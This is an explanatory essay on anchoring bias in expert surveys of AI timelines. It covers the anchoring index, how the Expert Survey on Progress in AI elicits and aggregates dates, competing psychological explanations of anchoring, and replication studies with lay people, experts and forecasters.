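# Anchoring in expert forecasts of AI timelines, and how to ask for estimates without it

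## What anchoring is, and how experts are asked for AI dates

Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates that are too close to a number seen or heard beforehand. It matters for forecasts of AI timelines, the dates by which AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, because much of the evidence comes from experts' estimates, and experts rarely give an estimate without first coming across a number. If a researcher sees "2030" or "50 years" before estimating when human-level AI will arrive, how much does that change the estimate, if at all?

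The published dates differ a good deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the field for the research institute RAND. Prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power, they report, put artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above) in the 2030s, while a large 2023 survey of AI researchers arrived at 2047 for a related milestone. They add that precise dates remain highly sensitive to choices of definition and method. An anchoring effect would be one such sensitivity, and an awkward one, since a reader who sees only the final date cannot detect it. (The "biological anchors" method of forecasting AI, which estimates the computation an AI system would need by comparison with brains and evolution, is unrelated to anchoring despite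 its name.)

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The standard demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question.

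Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that researchers use the word "anchoring" for the procedure, the result and the mental process behind it. An anchor is a number that a person meets before giving an estimate and that may pull the estimate towards it. The anchoring effect is the shift that the anchor causes, all else being equal. Why the shift happens is a separate question. The effect is well established for numbers that experimenters consider arbitrary. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies.

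To compare the effect across questions with different units, researchers use an index from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median answer (high anchor)} - \text{median answer (low anchor)}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions averaged 0.49, according to *Fooling with facts* (2019), a paper on a large online prediction experiment.

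One way to read the index is as a weight. Suppose that a person who would have answered *x* without an anchor instead answers (1 − *w*)*x* + *wA* after meeting the anchor *A*. Two groups with the same *x* and with anchors *H* and *L* then differ by *w*(*H* − *L*), and dividing by *H* − *L* leaves *w*. On the wheel-of-fortune numbers *w* is 0.36 and *x* comes out at about 34%, as if the participants had given the wheel a little over a third of the weight. (Two medians can't test this model, which has two unknowns. It is only a way to picture the number.)

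Jacowitz and Kahneman first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as anchors. In an invented example for an AI date, the calibration group's 15th percentile is 2032 and its 85th is 2070. A second group considers 2032 first and gives a median of 2041, and a third considers 2070 first and gives a median of 2052. The medians differ by 11 years and the anchors by 38, so the index is 11/38, or about 0.29.

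Medians are sensible here because answers about AI dates have long tails. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, one set of 248 date answers from researchers had a median of about 2050 and a mean of 2074. A few answers several centuries away can obscure a difference between group means.

A one-sided version of the index measures how far a single anchored group has moved from an unanchored one, as a fraction of the distance to the anchor. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* adapted this version by using an official figure in place of the unanchored group, because respondents found it hard to estimate how common such diseases are without a hint. There is no official figure for the arrival of human-level AI, so a one-sided index for AI dates needs experts who will give estimates without first seeing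 an anchor.

### From three answers to one forecast

Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's belief into a number or a probability distribution. The most prominent case for AI dates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues.

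They asked about two broad milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern whether such machines are feasible, not whether they are adopted, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models drafted and researchers then checked, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the term for a machine that can do most human professions about as well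 as a typical human, which is a much less demanding standard.

Each ESPAI respondent gets one of two question formats throughout. Fixed-years questions give time spans and ask for probabilities, such as the chances that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Fixed-probabilities questions give probabilities and ask for times, such as how many years it will take for the chance of FAOL to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Müller and Bostrom used the second format for HLMI, with the same three probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* uses both formats, under the names "fixed date" and "fixed probability".

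Either way, the respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues then fit a curve to the three points to represent all the respondent's beliefs about the date. The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, *F*(*t*), which rises from zero today towards 100% and has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale. For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, fitted it by least squares, choosing the shape and scale that minimise the sum of (*F*(*tᵢ*) − *pᵢ*)² over the three pairs.

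A respondent might answer 5, 20 and 50 years when asked how long it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years passes close to all three points. On that curve, the probability is about 24% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50. If asked a fixed-years question about the same milestone, this person should give roughly those probabilities. The two formats are logically equivalent in this sense, because they sample different points on one curve. Grace and colleagues made the same point about the 2016 survey, but found that respondents did not treat the formats as equivalent.

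In the last step, the survey team averages all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. This gives one curve, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. The two formats get equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Averaging helps cancel errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove the effect of an anchor that every respondent has seen. If each person's date moves 30% of the way towards the same number, the average of those dates also moves 30% of the way. The spread between the dates shrinks too, so the experts appear to agree more than they do.

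### Where a number comes before the answer

Survey methodologists already worry about anchors that nobody intended, as *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) notes in the course of proposing to use anchors on purpose, to shift people's beliefs and study the consequences. In a survey about AI dates, a respondent may meet a number in several places:

- In the question. A fixed-years question usually contains 10, 20 and 50 years; a fixed-probabilities question contains 10%, 50% and 90%.
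- In earlier questions, including the respondent's own answers to them. Before dating FAOL, people in the 2023 survey dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Even within one question, the first of the three answers comes before the other two. Tversky and Kahneman thought this mattered: ranges that people meant to contain the truth 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time, which they blamed partly on people starting from a best guess and not moving far enough away from it.
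- In example figures, which a survey designer adds to show what a completed answer looks like.
- In current benchmark values. Someone who has to forecast an AI system's score on a test next year will usually want to know today's score.
- In published forecasts. An expert who answers in 2026 has quite possibly come across 2047, or a prediction market's date in the 2030s, long before opening the questionnaire.

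These numbers may not all matter equally. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchoring is reduced or absent for incidental numbers, which people see without comparing them to what they are estimating. The span in a fixed-years question is hardly incidental, since respondents must think about it to answer. It is less clear whether an example figure in the instructions counts as incidental.

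### Telling anchoring apart from framing and learning

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two wordings of what is logically the same question. Anchoring is one possible cause. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tested two formats similar to the ESPAI's. They took 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group for values that they thought the true quantity had a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. A second group received the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true quantity lay above or below them. If the format had made no difference, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, equivalent to a probability of 90%. Their median odds were 3 to 1, or 75%.

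Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, either on the stated value or on even odds. That is plausible, but one group gave quantities and the other gave odds, so the tasks differed as well as the numbers. The AI surveys, in which fixed-years questions have yielded later dates, have the same problem. A drift towards even odds would flatten a respondent's curve, raising the low probabilities and lowering the high ones, but would leave the 50% date about where it was. Anchoring on even odds therefore can't fully explain the later dates. The gap between HLMI and FAOL, roughly 70 years at the 50% mark in the 2023 survey, is even harder to interpret, because the two sets of questions differ in their definitions, instructions and preceding questions.

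Learning can also look like anchoring. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone who values an inherited antique chair by starting from a local dealer's price for a very similar one. That price is an informative anchor, a number that a sensible person could treat as evidence, so moving towards it is reasonable. A benchmark score or a colleague's forecast can be informative in the same way. The weight *w* should be zero for an arbitrary anchor and above zero for an informative one, though usually nobody knows how far above. In *Fooling with facts*, the mean anchoring index across 13,000 predictions was 0.61, higher than Jacowitz and Kahneman's. But the hints mostly told participants how large the quantity had been in the past, so some of that 0.61 presumably reflects reasonable use of evidence.

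For this reason Chapman and Johnson concentrate on anchors that plainly carry no information. If people agree that a number is irrelevant and it moves them anyway, the movement is hard to defend as a rational use of evidence. An obviously irrelevant number also deals with a subtler problem, which is that participants may assume an experimenter would not mention a number without a reason. One of their examples happens to involve a date. Participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe after considering a number made from their own phone numbers. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes the recipe: take the last three digits, add 400, say whether the defeat came before or after that year, then estimate the year. The guesses tracked the phone numbers. (Attila lost in 451.)

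A clean test of anchoring gives everyone the same question and the same information, while an arbitrary number varies at random from person to person. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses this design with language models instead of people, and also measures the response to a credible source. Each item comes once without an anchor, then with a high or a low number described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and then with the same two numbers described as coming from a reliable reference source. The anchoring effect is the gap between the answers given with the high and low numbers in the random version. Any further gap in the "reliable" version is a response to the supposed source.

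The Attila procedure would work for AI with little change. Each expert would see a year drawn at random from a range such as 2030 to 2070, say whether HLMI will come before or after it, and then give a date. The experts would have to be told that the year was random. Otherwise, an expert who saw "2030" could reasonably take it as a hint about what the survey's designers consider plausible, and the shift in answers would again reflect both anchoring and learning.

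## Why a first number moves an estimate

Psychologists can easily produce an anchoring effect, but they disagree about its cause. The cause matters to survey designers because each explanation suggests a different remedy. If respondents stop thinking too early, giving them more time or a reason to be accurate should help. If they take the first number as a hint, convincing them that it was drawn at random should be enough.

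A hypothetical case makes the explanations easier to compare. In 2026, an AI researcher believes that HLMI is roughly 15 to 40 years away, which means between 2041 and 2066, with the middle at about 2053. Before asking her for a date, an interviewer asks whether HLMI will come before or after 2035, and she says "after". What date does she give next?

### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. Jacowitz and Kahneman later described people as stopping at the first value they find acceptable, which is the edge of their plausible range nearest the anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises a similar account by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2006), in which people try values further and further from the anchor until one seems plausible enough to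 choose.

The researcher would therefore move up from 2035, reject every year before 2041, and stop there, about 12 years short of the middle of her range. If the interviewer had asked about 2080, she would have come down to 2066. Anchors 45 years apart would give answers 25 years apart, an anchoring index of 0.56. Replacing 2035 with 2030 would change nothing, since she would still stop at 2041. A fixed weight *w* on the anchor therefore describes this process poorly, because the pull should level off once the anchor is outside her range. In 1994, Chapman and Johnson found that the pull partly levelled off. Raising an already unrealistic anchor added less to the bias than raising a realistic one by the same amount.

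That result comes from the evidence review in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017). The best evidence the paper cites for adjustment comes from people who supply their own starting point. For example, Americans who estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often recall 212°F and work downwards. Time pressure, mental load and alcohol make these adjustments smaller, and paying people for accuracy makes them larger.

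The explanation works less well when the anchor is already plausible. Northcraft and Neale (1987) used prices between $65,900 and $83,900 as anchors for a house listed at $74,900. All of these were acceptable values, so people had no reason to move away from them, yet their estimates followed the anchors. Paying people for accuracy has also usually failed to reduce the effect when the experimenter supplied the number, which led Epley and Gilovich to conclude that people adjust only from numbers they thought of themselves. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) then found that payment can reduce the effect for both kinds of number, but only if people know which way to adjust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in a single direction away from an anchor.

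If adjustment is the cause, the remedy is to keep people thinking for longer and to make sure they know which direction to adjust. The researcher knows that 2035 is too early. If the number had been 2050, she wouldn't have known whether to move earlier or later, and extra effort might not have helped.

### Remembering what fits the number

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) attributed anchoring to the comparison question people answer before giving their own estimate. They suggested that when people are asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, they test whether it could be 3,000 miles long by looking for facts that fit. They might picture the river running from the north of the United States to the south. If the question mentions 200 miles instead, they might picture only Louisiana. These facts are still fresh in their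 minds when they give their own estimate, so they base it on a one-sided selection of what they know. Psychologists call this selective accessibility.

In the first of three studies, 32 students said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, or answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. Half then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. The switch from height to width shouldn't have mattered if the number alone caused the effect by serving as a first candidate for the answer.

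In another of the studies, 67 students took longer to compare a quantity with a plausible anchor than with an absurd one, but they then gave an estimate faster after the plausible anchor, as if they had already recalled the relevant facts. The account also implies that an anchor should have little effect if it only brings to mind what people would have recalled anyway when making the estimate, and *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* reports results consistent with this. Some of the original evidence is thin, though, as the gate and cathedral study had eight people in each condition.

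Absurd anchors are the main difficulty for the idea that an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that support it. The timed students were also asked whether the river Elbe was longer or shorter than 45,000 km, and whether Gandhi lived to more or less than 140. These numbers moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones, although presumably nobody can recall facts suggesting that the Elbe is longer than the Earth's circumference. Strack and Mussweiler thought that people might use general knowledge to rule out an absurd anchor, then move to the edge of the plausible range and test that value instead, but they described their data on this point as merely suggestive.

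In the AI case, the researcher considers what it would take for HLMI to arrive by 2035. She thinks about how quickly coding systems have improved and how much companies are spending on chips. She still answers "after", but with these facts in mind, she says 2046. If the interviewer had asked about 2070, she might have thought first about robots that struggle with housework. Selective recall, unlike adjustment to the edge of a range, should also work when the anchor is inside her range.

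The remedy is to supply the missing facts. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that considering reasons why the anchor might be wrong ("considering the opposite") compensates for selective accessibility, the tendency to think mainly of facts that fit the anchor. Before giving her date, the researcher would list reasons why 2035 is too early. This might push her date too late, since asking for reasons on one side also brings to mind only some of the facts. Asking for reasons on both sides seems safer when nobody knows the true date.

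### A stretched scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor often changes how people use the response scale without changing what they believe. After someone has thought about a small number, a large number feels even larger, so they choose a smaller one to express the same impression. The researcher's impression might be that HLMI is "a long way off, but within a career". Having just thought about nine years, she feels that 27 years is too long for that and writes 21, even though her expectations haven't changed.

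Frederick and Mochon found that exposure to a number changed later answers on the same scale, but not related judgments on similar scales. If the number had changed people's beliefs, both sets of answers should have changed.

However, *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the value that people had considered immediately beforehand had little effect. A stretched scale should presumably respond most to the latest number. One of Strack and Mussweiler's studies is awkward for the theory too. Students compared the Antarctic's winter temperature with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated the temperature in Hawaii. Those who had considered the lower number gave higher estimates, whereas a stretched scale would have produced lower ones. (This was another study with 32 students.)

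If scale distortion is right, interviewers should ask for the estimate on a different scale from the anchor. After mentioning 2035, they could ask for the probability of HLMI by mid-century, or whether HLMI will come before some other technology. Anchoring would also do less harm, because it would mislead people who read the expert's date but leave her own beliefs and plans unchanged.

### Taking the question as a hint

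Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of asking half an audience whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, and the other half whether he was older or younger than 75. The second half tend to give higher estimates of his age. Chapman and Johnson's worry applies here, because the audience may assume that the speaker had a reason for mentioning the number. Lieder and colleagues consider this assumption sensible in everyday conversation, where people usually cooperate and say relevant things. Our researcher may suppose that the survey's designers chose 2035 because informed opinion divides at about that date, and may move the estimate towards it.

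If anchoring came from conversational inference, where people take the number as a suggestion, an anchor should stop affecting estimates once people know it is irrelevant. Strack and Mussweiler told participants that the numbers were randomly selected, and still found an effect. The researchers also doubted that anyone could take 45,000 km as a suggestion for the length of the Elbe. *Comparing Is Believing* (1999) therefore judged conversational inference insufficient to explain anchoring, as it did adjustment and the priming of bare numbers.

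That evidence is stronger against inference as the whole explanation than against inference as part of it. Strack and Mussweiler picked their numbers deliberately, and Tversky and Kahneman rigged their wheel to stop at 10 or 65. Participants who heard that a number was random didn't necessarily believe it. Experimenters have tried to solve this problem with draws that respondents can see are random, such as a roll of dice on the table, but the results have been mixed.

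### Stopping when more thought costs too much

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, took up the idea of adjustment again and asked how much of it a sensible person would do. In the full version of their model, the estimate starts at the anchor and changes in small random steps. The person is more likely to accept a step if it leads to a more probable value. After enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on the starting point. But every step takes time, so the person chooses the number of steps *t* that minimises

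$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{x}_t - x| + c\,t$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after *t* steps, *x* is the true value and *c* is the cost of a step, in the same units as the error. The best *t* is usually small, and so the estimate keeps some of its bias towards the anchor.

A simplified version shows how this would work for the AI researcher. She starts at 9 years (2035) and would reach 27.5 years if she thought for long enough, a gap of 18.5 years. Suppose each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and she finds a step worth taking only if it brings her at least one year closer. She stops after six steps, with a gap of just under 5 years, and says 2049. If a step has to gain at least two years, she stops after three and says 2044. If a quarter of a year is enough, she stops after 13 and says 2052.

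In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with bus departures. Participants saw when a passenger had reached a stop, said whether he would depart before or after a given time, and then predicted when he would depart. Depending on the round, they lost points for every second they took, for every unit of error, for both or for neither. The experimenters estimated that people moved 44% of the way from a starting point towards the right answer when they lost points only for errors, and 25% when they lost points only for time. On average, people predicted a delay of 10.0 minutes after a low anchor and 12.1 minutes after a high one.

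The comparison between conditions is fairly good evidence that people ration their effort. The percentages are harder to interpret because nobody could know exactly when a bus would leave. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions vary less than the actual times do, so some of the shortfall isn't anchoring. The fitted starting points were also oddly close, at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, although the anchors were a whole bus interval apart (20 minutes in one example timetable), so it isn't obvious that people started from the anchors they had just considered. Because the experiment used only two levels of each cost, Lieder and colleagues could not show that people adjust their effort gradually, as the model requires.

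The remedy for anchoring is to give forecasters enough time to think and a strong reason to avoid errors. That is difficult with AI timelines, because a busy researcher filling in a long questionnaire has little time to spare, and no one will check her answer for decades.

### How the predictions differ

These explanations can be true together. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* notes earlier proposals that people mostly adjust from numbers they generate themselves and mostly recall selectively after numbers that others provide, though both processes may contribute. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* suggests that people's reluctance to choose values that seem extreme may also contribute. Researchers could still learn which process matters most for forecasts of AI timelines by changing one feature of the question at a time.

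| Cause | Anchor inside her range (2045) | Anchor she knows is random | Answer on a different scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to the edge of a range | No pull | Pull remains | Pull remains if she still starts from the anchor |
| Selective recall | Pull | Pull remains | Pull remains |
| Scale distortion | Pull | Pull remains | Pull disappears |
| Inference from the question | Pull | Pull disappears | Pull remains |
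| Costly thought | Pull, weaker with more time | Pull remains if she still starts from the anchor | Pull remains if she still starts from the anchor |

### When it is reasonable to follow the number

Under simple assumptions, one can calculate how far an expert should move towards an informative anchor. Suppose that her belief is a bell curve with its centre at *x* and a standard deviation of σ, and that she treats the anchor *A* as someone else's independent estimate, with a typical error of *s*. The best combined estimate is the weighted average from the earlier discussion of the anchoring index, (1 − *w*)*x* + *wA*, with

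$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

If the researcher's range of 15 to 40 years is one standard deviation either side of the middle, σ is 12.5 years. If she thinks the survey's designers are as well informed as she is, *s* is also 12.5, *w* is one half and she should answer 2044. If she thinks their typical error is twice hers, or 25 years, *w* is 0.2 and she should answer 2050. A colleague who also puts their typical error at 25 years, and has the same middle but a range of only 22 to 33 years, should move less than a year. People who know less should therefore shift more, even if they are perfectly rational.

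Collins applies this reasoning to an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). They told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate at predicting which students would pass a class, when its real accuracy was much lower. When people followed its wrong predictions, the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that it was reasonable to trust the stated accuracy. He also points out that whatever made people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong also made them less likely to follow it when it was right. He thinks people more often give good advice too little weight than too much, and that the difficult part is judging how much it deserves. The same goes for a forecaster who sees a reliable trend in benchmark scores, so shifting an estimate less in response to the trend isn't automatically better.

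The defence doesn't cover arbitrary anchors, for which *s* is effectively infinite. It also fails if the expert counts the same evidence twice. Someone whose range already accounts for the 2047 survey result has no reason to move it again when an interviewer mentions 2047. Round numbers, such as the 10, 20 and 50 years in the ESPAI's fixed-years questions, probably reflect convenience more than any view about AI.

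A shared anchor is a more serious problem because averaging doesn't remove it, even when every respondent behaves sensibly. Survey designers who mention 2035 get part of their own guess back, and may mistake it for independent agreement among a thousand experts. The argument that further thought isn't worth the effort has a similar gap. Stopping early may be the best use of the researcher's afternoon, but the people who later rely on her date are left with the error and gain nothing from the time she saved.

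### Why AI dates might be exposed, and how expertise might protect

There are several reasons to expect strong anchoring in forecasts of AI timelines. Jacowitz and Kahneman found larger effects when people were more uncertain, and a range of 15 to 40 years is wide. Forecasters also have no feedback to learn from, because HLMI has not arrived. According to the review chapter *Anchoring effect*, Plous (1989) found anchoring in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, which is perhaps the closest precedent. Finally, dates have no upper limit, unlike percentages. A respondent can answer 2060, 2100 or 2300, so a high anchor has more room to move an estimate than a low one, which can't move it into the past.

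Expertise might offset some of this. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that people who knew about the quantity were immune to anchoring, though Northcraft and Neale found that expertise only reduced the effect. The kind of knowledge an expert has may matter. Strack and Mussweiler expected no effect on people who already have an answer in memory. For example, asking people whether they are over 40 shouldn't change the age they then report. No one knows the date of HLMI the way they know their own age. A machine-learning researcher who settled on 2045 last year can repeat that answer, but one who knows a lot about training methods and has never thought about a date has more material for selective recall.

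Experiments could test both predictions. If anchoring affects experts more on the date of HLMI than on familiar questions, arbitrary anchors set at the same percentiles of unanchored answers should produce a larger anchoring index for that date than for next year's score on a familiar benchmark, even among the same experts. If expertise and prior commitment to a date protect against anchoring, experts should show a smaller index than lay people on the HLMI question, and experts who had already committed to a date should show the smallest.

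## Controlled experiments on anchoring, with lay people, experts and forecasters

Psychologists and economists have tested anchoring on students, estate agents, lawyers and players of a forecasting game, but they have rarely asked about dates decades away. How well the results apply to AI timelines depends mainly on what people did with the anchor and how much they already knew about the quantity they were estimating.

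### How large the effect is

Jacowitz and Kahneman gave 156 psychology students at Berkeley questionnaires about 15 quantities. For the length of the Mississippi, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after people had considered 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after they had considered 2,000. The anchoring index was 0.62 for this question and ranged from 0 to 0.93 across all the questions.

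The effect holds up in much larger samples. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. The researchers changed the procedure slightly, giving participants one of two true statements, that Chicago had more than 200,000 people or that it had fewer than 5 million, instead of asking whether the population was above or below the anchor. The index in the last column uses means because those are the published averages.

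| Quantity | Low statement | High statement | Mean after low | Mean after high | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | more than 100 | fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | more than 200,000 | fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest | more than 2,000 ft | less than 45,500 ft | 11,800 ft | 34,500 ft | 0.52 |
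| San Francisco to New York | more than 1,500 miles | less than 6,000 miles | 2,850 miles | 3,990 miles | 0.25 |

The gaps between the groups were smaller than in 1995, but the standardised effect was larger. A standardised effect is the gap divided by the spread of the answers, so it can go up when people agree more, even if the anchor moved them less. That makes it a poor guide to how many years an anchor might add to a forecast.

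The same caution applies to the average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. However, roughly 94% of the variation between the effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular kind of question, and the conditions that make the effect larger or smaller matter more.

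An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes new experiments on 1,968 people, with a preregistered analysis plan. In those experiments, as in the older literature, the effect was smaller when people knew more about the quantity and when the anchor measured something different from what they were estimating. Incentives were associated with smaller effects in the older literature but did not reduce the effect in the new experiments.

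### Numbers that people only see

In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that a number could affect people's estimates even if nobody asked them to think about it. In one study, people read about a new phone called either the P17 or the P97, then estimated what share of its sales would be in the United States. Those who read about the P97 gave higher estimates. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this study with a far larger sample and found no effect. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a critique of this line of research, notes that a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion as the critique.

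This is mildly reassuring for surveys. A date in the title of a questionnaire, or a page number, probably does little.

A 2011 survey of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, included an informal test of anchoring. The survey asked its 1,090 respondents for the date of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and transform the world. The median answer was 2080, and a quarter of the answers were later than 2150. Some readers worried that an earlier question, about whether humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe, had anchored people on 2100. According to *2011 Survey Results*, the organiser changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference, with a slight trend opposite to the one anchoring would produce.

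That is weak evidence of no effect. The organiser compared the two sets of answers with a t-test, which compares means, despite having called the mean useless because some people had given enormous numbers. The first 104 people to answer may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing the medians of two randomly chosen groups would have been more informative.

### Numbers that people know are random

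The review chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a standard cover story for making an anchor seem irrelevant. The experimenter tells participants that the session is a pretest for a general-knowledge questionnaire and that a device like a wheel of fortune chose the numbers.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) instead gave people a number they could see was arbitrary. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for a bottle of wine, a cordless keyboard and several other products, then named the most they would pay. Students with higher digits were willing to pay more for every product. Bergman and colleagues (2010) got fairly similar results in Sweden. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found no effect when they rolled dice to get the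 number in front of 79 students in Los Angeles, and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) also found none with dice and a bottle of wine.

Visible dice may have removed participants' suspicion that the number meant something. But the two failed replications also asked for selling prices, while the original asked for buying prices, so it's hard to know which change mattered. When Chapman and Johnson asked participants in a similar experiment what they thought was going on, around a third said they had considered the anchor informative. The correlation between anchor and answer was about four times weaker among them than among everyone else, whereas it should have been stronger if suspicion explained the effect.

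The price someone would pay for wine also has no correct value, which makes it an odd comparison for a forecast. A later LessWrong survey used a factual question. Respondents fetched a random three-digit number from a website, said whether the tallest redwood tree was more or less than that many feet high, and then estimated its height. Among 578 Americans, each extra 100 feet in the random number added about 14 feet to the estimate, a weight of 0.14. Jacowitz and Kahneman had found a weight of 0.55 when they asked students the same question with anchors of 180 and 1,200 feet, which they did not present as random. Long-standing members of the forum, who presumably knew more about anchoring, were no less affected than newcomers.

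So an openly random number probably affects estimates less than one that appears in a question without explanation, but it may still have some effect. Most numbers in AI surveys are unexplained, and a respondent who reads "within 20 years" has no reason to think the 20 is random.

### Whether expertise helps

Northcraft and Neale showed estate agents and business students round a house and gave them a thick packet of information about it, including a listing price that varied between participants. The agents' valuations followed the listing price almost as closely as the students' did. Kahneman (2011) later put the anchoring index at 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students.

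Sellers usually have some idea what their house is worth, so a listing price is an informative anchor and some of the 0.41 may have been reasonable. But only a small minority of the agents named the listing price among the main things they had considered. Either they didn't notice its influence or they didn't want to admit to it, so their own accounts of how they reached a valuation were a poor guide to the effect.

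In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested anchors that had no value as evidence. In one experiment, around fifty German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and threw a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Each participant said whether the right sentence was higher or lower than the total, then gave a sentence. The average was about 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, an index of 0.42. Experience did not reduce the effect. The sample is small, and the result contrasts with the dice experiments with wine, which found no effect. However, Palo Alto University summarises a meta-analysis of about 30 years of legal experiments, which concludes that anchoring does occur in legal decisions and that its strength seems to depend on the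 situation.

Knowledge reduces the effect in the meta-analysis, but expertise doesn't help these professionals, probably because expertise and knowledge of the answer aren't the same. An estate agent can know a great deal about houses without knowing what a particular house is worth. *What have I just done?* describes a study by Smith and colleagues (2013) that separated knowledge from other personal qualities by asking Americans and Indians about both countries. Americans followed anchors less when they judged facts about the United States than when they judged facts about India, and Indians showed the reverse. Neither group was generally better at resisting anchors, but both resisted them more when they knew the answer or something close to it.

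Studies of software developers and other people who estimate how long work will take have found similar results. *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) reviews this research and reports that people with more years in the profession followed anchors less, although their estimates were still biased. People who had done a similar task before were also less affected. Lorko and colleagues consider these findings incidental because researchers had not assigned participants to different amounts of experience. They add that experience of a task is not the same as experience of estimating its duration. Similarly, an AI researcher has years of practice at building systems but perhaps none at predicting when milestones will be reached.

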